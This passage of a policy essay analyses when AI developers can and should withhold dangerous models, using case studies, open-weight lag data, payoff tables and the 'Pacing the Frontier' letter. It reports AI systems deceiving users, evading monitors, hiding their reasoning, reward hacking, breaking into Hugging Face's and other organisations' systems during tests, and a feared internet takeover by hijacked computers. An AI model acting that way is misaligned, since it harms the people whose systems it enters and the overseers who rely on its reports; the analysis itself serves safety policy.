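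Choosing trustworthy users would not have made GPT-6.1 honest, so OpenAI had to change the model itself. Mythos Preview posed risks both from misuse and from its own behavior, so Anthropic chose its partners carefully and warned them about where to use it.

It is also easier for a company to withhold a model for bad behaviour than for hacking ability. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work, so OpenAI's commercial interest largely matched its safety concerns. The two conflict when the concern is hacking ability, because customers will pay for it. GPT-6.1 was the only one of the four models that its developer refused to release at all, but it was probably also a worse product in an important respect. No developer in these cases permanently withheld a model because it was too capable.

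### What the cases prove about the ability to withhold

These cases show that a developer could choose not to release a model, in the weaker sense that developers are able to withhold a finished one. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public while demand for its products was doubling. OpenAI stopped training runs and dropped a launch that was only days or weeks away. Both companies controlled their models, and nobody forced them to release the models.

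There is less evidence that a developer can withstand the consequences of holding a model back. OpenAI and Anthropic did, but mostly for weeks or months, and they had other good models to sell in the meantime. They had also found the problems before release, which they might not manage with a model that hid its faults during testing.

The sample is also biased, because it contains only decisions that companies announced or journalists uncovered. A developer that had serious doubts about a model but released it anyway would have no reason to publicise them. We therefore can't infer from the four known cases how often developers hold models back when they should. Those cases also involve only two companies, both of which had published rules on dangerous models and had good reason to look responsible.

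Above all, the cases can't show what a developer would do with a model worth far more to it. Suppose a company has yearly sales of $30 billion, as Anthropic had in April 2026, and a new model would raise them by 10 per cent. Holding the model back for 50 days would cost about $410 million. If another model would triple the company's sales, holding it back for two years would cost $120 billion, almost 300 times as much. Assume that both models could do the same harm and that withholding is worthwhile when *p* > *C*/*H*. A company that would withhold the first model at a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster would then withhold the second only if the chance were about 29 per cent. Apart from Anthropic's sales, these figures are invented, but the costs in the four actual cases were all much closer to the lower one.

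Some valuable models might be easy to withhold from the public but still be dangerous. Understanding AI raised the possibility that Anthropic would begin to reserve its best models for its own use. A model that could automate AI research might be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product, and selling it would help competitors catch up. The developer could then lose little by withholding it, while running thousands of copies internally. It would give up much more if it also stopped using the model. The closest precedents for such a decision are OpenAI's training pauses in August and September, and the only one with a stated length lasted two weeks.

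## How much harm withholding prevents

Holding a model back rarely keeps an ability out of the world for good, because other developers are working towards the same thing. It buys time, and how much that time is worth depends on how long the others need and what people do while they wait. A simple account is:

**net harm prevented = harm added per month × months of delay − benefits forgone**

The harm added per month is the marginal risk of release, averaged over all possible outcomes, so a 1 per cent monthly chance of a $10 billion attack counts as $100 million a month. The months of delay end when the same users could get an equally capable model elsewhere. The benefits forgone are what honest users would have achieved with the model in that time, including defenders' work finding and fixing security flaws.

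Suppose releasing a model would add $100 million of harm a month. It would also bring ordinary benefits of $60 million a month, plus a one-time gain of $150 million in the first weeks, when defenders would use the model to fix the worst flaws in their systems.

| Invented figures | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | $300 million | $700 million |
| Benefits forgone | $330 million | $570 million |
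| Net harm prevented | −$30 million | $130 million |

Withholding this model does slightly more harm than good with a three-month lead, but is clearly worthwhile with a seven-month lead. The length of the lead matters only because of the one-time gain from release. Without that gain, every month of withholding would be worth $40 million. If the monthly benefits of release were larger than the monthly harm, a longer lead would only increase the net loss from withholding.

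A developer can keep much of the single gain by giving the model to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. If those defenders achieve $120 million of the $150 million gain, even the three-month lead is worth $90 million.

The account leaves out the risk from using the model inside the company, which withholding it from release does not reduce. Suppose staff keep using it, with a 0.1 per cent chance each month of an accident that costs $10 billion. The expected loss is then $10 million a month, or $70 million over seven months.

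### How far open-weight models trail

The delay ends at the latest when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, at least for people with the hardware to run it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days between the two releases.

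The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An open equivalent of Fable 5.1 therefore took about two months to appear, and an equivalent of the stronger Fable 5.2 had not yet appeared. In Raschka's earlier examples, the lag at release ranges from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, with no clear trend.

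In cybersecurity the lag seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cyber tests. Mantell and Stewart report that, as of October, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on it, compared with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview from April. Six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no open-weight model had quite matched it on this index. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so a five-point difference may not mean much.

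The British institute's own tests suggest a shorter lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In March 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told the US government that open models might be about two years behind (MIRI 2024). It based that figure on a single pair of models and called it naive.

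All these lags are measured from the day a closed model went on sale. A developer that withholds a model may have finished it months before it would have gone on sale, and competitors can't distil a model they have no access to, so the wait for an equally capable model could be longer than the published lags. It could also be shorter, because a rival may sell such a model well before an open-weight one appears.

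The substitute may also be more dangerous than the withheld model would have been. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received. A hosted model with working filters would have refused some of them. Adam Gleave, who heads the safety research firm FAR.AI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". Withholding the hosted model therefore protects very little once such a substitute is available.

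### Whom the delay affects

Withholding an AI system delays some people much longer than others, which a single figure for the months of delay doesn't show. A spy agency might steal the weights within weeks, while a volunteer who maintains free software has to wait for a public release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically, using three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as states and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders spread across many organisations.

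The paper compares four policies a developer can choose: keeping the model under controlled access, giving it to selected defenders for a while before publishing the weights, publishing the weights at once with safeguards built in, or publishing them with almost none.

Under controlled access, each group finds a substitute at a certain rate per year, written λ. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still being without a substitute after *t* years is

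**e^(−λt)**

Commey's starting values are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months for an equal model. After a year, an adversary has a 39 per cent chance of still lacking one, and a defender has a 50 per cent chance. An immediate release would give the model to both groups, so it would add more to defenders' abilities than to adversaries', provided that the model is equally useful to both.

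The paper's main result is that withholding gives adversaries a head start if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. The result reverses if defenders are faster. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much ability to adversaries as to defenders. The result can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Neither version settles whether to release the model, because opportunistic attackers matter too. They are unlikely to find a substitute on their own, so release gives them nearly all of the new ability. Withholding works about as well as anyone could hope against a disgruntled student with no money or contacts. Built-in safeguards can also deter such people, even though an expert can remove those safeguards.

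Commey also calculates the chance that selected defenders will put protection in place before sophisticated adversaries get an equal model. If defenders finish at a rate μ and the developer does not publish the weights in the meantime, the chance is

**μ / (μ + λ)**

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The paper sets μ at 2.5, which means that defenders need about five months on average. The table applies the formula to that value and three different waits for the adversaries.

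| Adversaries' average wait for an equal model | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 38% |
| 7 months | 59% |
| 13 months (Commey's starting value) | 72% |

The first two waits are close to the lags that Raschka and Epoch AI measured, but Commey warns against treating a lag between releases as the time a particular group needs. A criminal gang may take months to set up a model it has downloaded. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which puts it out of reach for most small organisations even though the weights are public.

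Commey compared the four policies by running the model with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, a defender-first period in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8 per cent. Controlled access came out best far more often when opportunistic misuse was severe, in 38.2 per cent of cases in the highest quarter of the severity range compared with 2.5 per cent in the lowest.

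Commey chose the ranges to illustrate how the factors interact and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not the odds that a policy is right. Controlled access comes out best in 7.7 per cent of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with wider ones. Commey also assumes that groups acquire substitutes independently, though a leak on a public website would reach adversaries and defenders on the same day, and treats a substitute as either adequate or useless. Nobody has measured the inputs that matter most, such as how long sophisticated attackers need or how many attackers would act only after a public release.

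In at least one real case, restrictions hindered defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, its staff first tried commercial models, which refused to analyse the attackers' commands because the commands looked like hacking. The staff then completed the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM 5.2, running on their own machines. Commey points out that no one compared the two approaches under equal conditions, so the case does not show how often such refusals occur or how much time they waste.

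### An estimate in deaths

Commey uses abstract units of welfare, but the forum essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* measures the harm of release in human lives. It was written soon after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and it considers what would happen if someone published the weights of a model with that ability.

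The author estimates that such open-weight models would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world in which such models exist only behind good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Covid-19 killed about 30 million people, and the author thinks the open-weight models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of a pandemic worse than Covid-19. The author stresses that the estimate is very uncertain and depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

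If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The author doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, but still advises people who worry most about AI takeover not to campaign against releasing such models. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study and retrain capable models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 per cent and believes both effects reduce it.

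The recommendation follows from the size of that larger risk. The author expects AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. Reducing that expected toll by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, as many as would be lost to a year of open weights. Someone who considers takeover much less likely, or thinks that open weights do little for safety research, should reach the opposite conclusion.

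One reader of the essay doubted the benefit to research, saying that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could withhold their most dangerous weights and still give researchers most of what they use. The author agreed that the benefit was uncertain. Another reader worried that a poorer state such as North Korea, which probably can't build a frontier model itself, could retrain a published one for weapons work.

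Even the author, who does not endorse releasing such models, would expect open weights to do more harm than good above certain levels of ability:

- The model can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast.
- It can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running without help.
- It can significantly speed up research into new biological weapons, though the author is less sure about this one.

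The trial by Hong and colleagues found no dramatic effect of mid-2025 models on what novices could do in a laboratory, so the figure of 100,000 deaths a year looks high for models of that generation. But METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that some closed models may have passed the essay's threshold for AI research, and open-weight models could do so within months. Publishing such open-weight models would probably be a mistake by the essay's standard.

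### What to do with the time

The head start gained by withholding a model helps only if somebody uses it. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the withheld model to look for flaws, write repairs and install them on people's machines. Installing the repairs is the slowest step and the most neglected. The Firefox experiment in Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) showed that a repair published late in the head start may help attackers who already have an open-weight model.

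In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to check reports of flaws found with AI and pass them to the people who can fix them. According to Commey, Gold Eagle has begun sorting reports but has not published figures on how quickly the flaws are fixed. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether giving defenders a head start has protected anybody. Commey sensibly suggests deciding when to end the head start by results, such as tested repairs and the share of important systems that have installed them, instead of by a date.

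A shortage of skilled people can limit defenders more than a shortage of time. In October 2026, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws, including one in the code-hosting software GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to repair the internet. He also expected the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. If the teams are already at capacity, giving them another month and a thousand more flaws to fix may not make anyone much safer.

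The developer can also use the time to improve its safeguards. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it said it wanted to let users deploy models of that class safely one day (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026), and it needs better safeguards to do that. In biology, the forum essay's author thinks that much stricter screening of DNA orders and customers could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but not from models that can do advanced weapons research.

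The time gained by withholding a model is sometimes worth little. If a hostile state already has an equal model, withholding another one doesn't weaken that state and may leave defenders worse equipped. Time also helps little if defenders are much slower than attackers. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average to deploy protection, while adversaries need three months to find a substitute. Withholding the model for a year then gives defenders an 11 per cent chance of finishing first, and withholding it forever would barely improve on that. A hospital that can't update its scanners without buying new ones faces roughly this problem.

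### Theft, accidents and power

A withheld model's weights can still be stolen, which ends the delay for everyone who gets a copy. MIRI mentions two early leaks, one of the weights of Meta's LLaMA-1 and one of the weights of a Mistral model, which someone posted anonymously on the message board 4chan. Both models had gone to people outside their developers' direct control. Keeping weights in a few well-guarded places makes a leak less likely, which is one reason to use a model only internally rather than share copies with partners. MIRI also describes research into models that would run only on particular chips, so that a stolen copy would be useless without them.

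Theft makes the problem of unequal delays worse. In Commey's model, if someone can get a substitute by several independent routes, the rates of those routes add up. Suppose a hostile state would need a year on average to build an equal model and two years to steal one. Its combined rate is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 a year, so its average wait is eight months. Poor security therefore shortens the wait for the people withholding is meant to stop, but not for honest defenders, who don't steal models.

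Accidents remain a danger even if a developer withholds a model. Shortly after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests, the first time in April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment did have access. Claude therefore did not need an unknown flaw to get out, as OpenAI's agents had. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them. Axios also reported that AISI had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during its cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5.

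The more a company uses a model internally, the more chances there are for an accident. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system that it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was using it heavily for programming, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory models that it routinely trains. Even without a release, Model 2 was already in use at a company whose tests had recently let other models onto strangers' computers.

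Keeping a powerful model private also gives its owner power over everyone else. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls the choice of who gets access to frontier models "a new form of power" and describes a private company having so much of it as uncomfortable. The article offers no obvious alternative, arguing that a government that forced companies to sell to their competitors would create other problems.

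Anthropic has already used this power against other AI developers. Fortune (2026) reported that when researchers tried to use Claude Fable 5 to build their own AI, the system switched them to a weaker model. After complaints that the switch was hidden, Anthropic made it visible. Jeremy Howard proposed the reverse policy, in which the company with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier research but would give everyone else access. This would stop the leader from pulling further ahead, but it would do little against misuse, because it gives the model to the people withholding is supposed to exclude.

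Commercial interest makes it harder to judge a company's reasons for restricting access. Commey notes that controlled access protects a developer's subscription income, its data about users and its hold over the companies that build on its models. The developer keeps those benefits even if the restriction makes nobody safer. Companies that publish weights have interests too, such as damaging a competitor's business, and they don't bear the harm that strangers do with their models.

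### Models that employees think no one should release

In November 2026, some of the people closest to the most advanced models said restricted release might no longer be enough. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release certain internal models. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates.

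These sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models get better at cheating to obtain their rewards in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safeguards. The most advanced models also sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. One researcher expected models smarter than people to be able to deceive them, which would defeat many current safety methods.

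Some employees thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models altogether. A third possibility was to keep future frontier models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through specialised products. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) compares this with how the two companies first deployed their most capable models. An Anthropic mathematician's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with an unreleased version of Claude, shows how the arrangement might work, since everyone can use the proof without having the model. It would preserve some of the benefits of release, but it would also concentrate even more power in the companies.

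OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training and included its own use of its models. Anthropic had said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and it pointed to its recent delay in training a model.

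Mills's article is good evidence that a serious dispute exists, but not that the employees are right. Its sources were anonymous, and it does not say how many of the companies' thousands of employees agree with them. Readers also can't examine the models. Still, the employees' description fits what the companies have published. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, and cancelled Astra's successor partly because it deceived users.

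If the employees are right, so is Anthropic's reply, and it has uncomfortable consequences for Anthropic. A model that its developer can't control is dangerous wherever it runs. Releasing it to millions of users would make it more dangerous by giving it more tools and opportunities, but a company that uses thousands of copies for its own research has already accepted a good part of the risk. To avoid that part, it would have to switch the model off or not train it.

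### Whether safety measures only postpone failure

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, go further and argue that safety measures might make the eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't save her from falling, but it will help her reach a height from which a fall could kill her. Anyone who cares about her should therefore refuse to hand it over. The argument about AI has the same four premises:

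1. A serious safety failure will certainly happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails than without them.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not do it.

A failure here means an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion hardly anyone will accept. They want defenders of AI safety to say which premise is false.

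An optimist would say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people, who write the code and enforce the rules. They add that near-perfect safety becomes increasingly hard to achieve, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happened, the more powerful the AI would be.

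These are good reasons to expect that some risk will always remain, but even a certain failure could be a very long time away. If people could reduce the risk of a failure to 0.1 per cent a year and hold it there, a failure would still be certain eventually, but the average wait would be 1,000 years. A climber who can expect to spend several lifetimes on the rock has little reason to refuse the chalk. If the risk kept falling fast enough, a failure might never happen.

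Others accept that failure is coming but want to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing a drug against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. But they doubt that such measures could keep up with ever more powerful AI, because undoing damage is usually harder than causing it.

The weakest part of the argument is its focus on the first failure, because the total harm from all failures is what matters. Cappelen and colleagues discuss this objection using the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and finally a city of 400,000. If someone can save only the village, the first successful attack will be on the town and will kill far more people. They agree that saving the village is still obviously right.

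They reply that the future of AI is less fixed than this. The loss of the village might frighten the others into protecting themselves. By their own figures, and leaving out the town, sacrificing the village's 2,000 people to save the city's 400,000 would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of the city's destruction by more than half a percentage point. People who hope that a "warning shot" will make governments take the danger seriously usually don't say who would die in it, but they are relying on the same reasoning.

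But the calculation assumes that preventing the small disaster does nothing to prevent the large one. Unlike chalk, which only helps the climber go higher, much safety work also makes later failures less likely. OpenAI's improved monitoring, for example, could catch a dangerous action by a future model as well as a minor one by Astra. People can also learn the same lesson from an accident that kills nobody, so there is no good reason to want a deadlier one. The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause some of its training and monitor its agents much more closely.

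That incident also shows how unreliable such lessons are. OpenAI had overlooked earlier signs of the same problem, and its first pause in training lasted only two weeks. If developers resume development soon after each failure, letting an early failure happen only adds its victims to those of later failures.

Some safety measures, however, can help AI become more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI that seems safe attracts more money, which could bring dangerous systems sooner. Withholding a model can have a similar effect if the developer uses it internally to build a stronger one. The public then avoids minor accidents that might have alarmed it, while the company's internal systems become more powerful. A pause in training stops systems from becoming more powerful, so the argument gives no reason to oppose one. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain kinds of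 AI research as a possible consequence of their view.

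## Whether a developer can afford to withhold while rivals release

A developer that withholds a model loses sales, and it loses more if a rival releases a similar model and takes its customers. It may therefore release its own model even if it believes that nobody should release such a model. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this happens.

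### Two payoff tables

Suppose developers A and B have each finished an equally dangerous model. The table gives their yearly profits in billions of dollars, with A's first. The figures are invented.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| **A releases** | 12, 3 | 8, 8 |

Suppose two rival developers, A and B, are each deciding whether to release a system. If B withholds, A earns 12 by releasing and 10 by withholding. If B releases, A earns 8 by releasing and 3 by withholding. A earns more by releasing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both release. Each then earns 8, because they compete on price for the same customers, when each would have earned 10 if both had withheld. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a developer that is certain its rival will withhold earns more by releasing.

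Now suppose that a released model has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs its developer $60 billion in damages and lost business. That risk reduces the expected profit of any developer that releases such a model by $3 billion a year.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 10, 10 | 3, 9 |
| **A releases** | 9, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B releases, A still does better by releasing too. But if B withholds, A now earns 10 by withholding and 9 by releasing. Mutual withholding and mutual release are both stable, because in either case neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. The outcome therefore depends on how much each developer trusts the other to withhold. If A thinks B will withhold with probability *q*, A can expect 10*q* + 3(1 − *q*) from withholding and 9*q* + 5(1 − *q*) from releasing. Withholding is better if *q* is above two thirds.

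If the expected loss is below $2 billion, the developers are still in a prisoner's dilemma, and each does better by releasing whatever the other does. Between $2 billion and $5 billion, each should withhold only if it trusts the other to withhold too. Above $5 billion, each should withhold even if the other releases.

This assumes that a developer can avoid the loss by withholding. But a disaster might turn the public against every AI company, so that a release by either developer costs both of them $3 billion on average. Mutual withholding is still stable in that case, but A has to be 83 per cent sure that B will withhold, because withholding no longer protects A if B releases.

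### Which table fits the evidence

Axios calls the companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". No AI developer has yet suffered a loss that would change the first table into the second. The Hugging Face break-in, the most serious incident so far, did not affect OpenAI's customers. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would also affect people with no connection to its developer. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the losses, unless a court makes the developer pay.

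But developers in a strict prisoner's dilemma would never hold back alone, and OpenAI did so in August, just after Anthropic said it didn't need to pause. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, though no one else had promised to wait. Those decisions make sense if releasing a faulty model would have hurt OpenAI more than a few weeks' delay would. The first table fits better when a model works well, customers want it and the danger is mainly to other people.

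### A race in which safety slows a team down

The payoff tables allow only two choices, but a developer can also release a model with more or less testing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as part of a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

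A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does one time in *n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

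***s* = μ/(*en*)**

or total safety if that figure is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because skimping on precautions matters less when teams differ greatly in capability.

Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas with μ set to 2.

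| Chance of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 67% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous when every team knows the others' capabilities. The strongest team then always wins, and it sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), that level is only 10 per cent. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

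Frontier developers publish benchmark scores and are seldom more than a few months apart, so they are fairly close to the case in which everyone knows everything, except about unreleased models. Keeping capabilities secret might therefore slow the race, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also prevent the trust that an agreement needs. The model assumes a single race with a single winner, which exaggerates the pressure, since OpenAI and Anthropic have each fallen behind and caught up several times.

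### When one developer is enough

A dangerous model can be released even if no developer is greedy. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 90 per cent chance of correctly deciding to withhold. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five withhold is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases is 41 per cent. With twenty developers, the chance of a release is 88 per cent. To keep it at 10 per cent with five developers, each would need about a 98 per cent chance of withholding.

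*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this problem for people who care only about the common good. If each acts on personal judgment and any one of them can go ahead, somebody will do so more often than is best for everyone. That person tends to be the one who most underestimates the harm. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

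The curse also means that trusting each rival may not be enough to justify withholding. In the second payoff table, a developer should withhold only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If it has four rivals, each independently 90 per cent likely to withhold, the chance that all four do is about 66 per cent, just below that threshold. The developer should therefore release, even though it has good reason to trust each of them. GPT-2 is a mild example, since several groups held back their copies but one published a full-sized model.

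*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people who know about the curse can allow for it. Suppose a developer thinks a new type of model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and its test gives the right answer nine times out of ten. If the model passes, the chance that it is safe rises to 90 per cent. If the developer then learns that two rivals ran equally good, independent tests on equivalent models and both found danger, the chance falls to 10 per cent. A sensible developer would then withhold the model, but this depends on the rivals sharing their results.

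*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the idea that acting without others' consent is usually harmful. Having several developers who can each release a model also protects the public against too much caution. If five developers decide independently, and each has a 90 per cent chance of wrongly withholding a harmless and useful model, there is still a 41 per cent chance that at least one releases it. Deferring to the most cautious developer therefore makes most sense when a mistaken release would do much more harm than a mistaken delay.

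### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text. The signatories warn that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

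Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives, among them Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording. On the first day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later counted 1,324.

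Support varied between companies. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening, when 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These figures are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing. An agreement that left out one capable developer would have the weakness that the unilateralist's curse describes.

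The most common complaint was that the statement's signatories could simply stop. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) argued that people outside the industry would take "competitive pressure" to mean that the companies didn't want to stop making money while others still were. It added that founders and chief scientists could have proposed a date, draft criteria or a coalition. Other critics suspected the leading companies of wanting rules that would keep out newcomers. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement played down the danger of extinction.

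"You could just stop" is poor advice in a prisoner's dilemma, though, because a developer that stops alone loses customers to a rival with an equally dangerous model. The complaint is fairer when applied to drafting an agreement, which the companies could have begun without the government. On 4 September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately.

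### The proposals of the autumn

In the essay *An Alien Mind*, published in early September, Pachocki went further than the statement. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but that broader interventions were also necessary. Mowshowitz summarizes Pachocki as thinking that the main remaining reason to build more powerful AI is to defend computers against other powerful AI. This reason depends on competition, since it would lose most of its force if everyone stopped.

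OpenAI was speeding up when Pachocki called for an industry slowdown. Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that the company reported that same day that its AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work.

About a week later Amodei published a plan with three steps. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
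2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

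Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Developers might behave this way in the second payoff table, where one developer's restraint gives the other a reason to hold back. But letting in evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with withholding a valuable model, so the exchange shows only that the two companies will match each other's small concessions.

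### The antitrust suit

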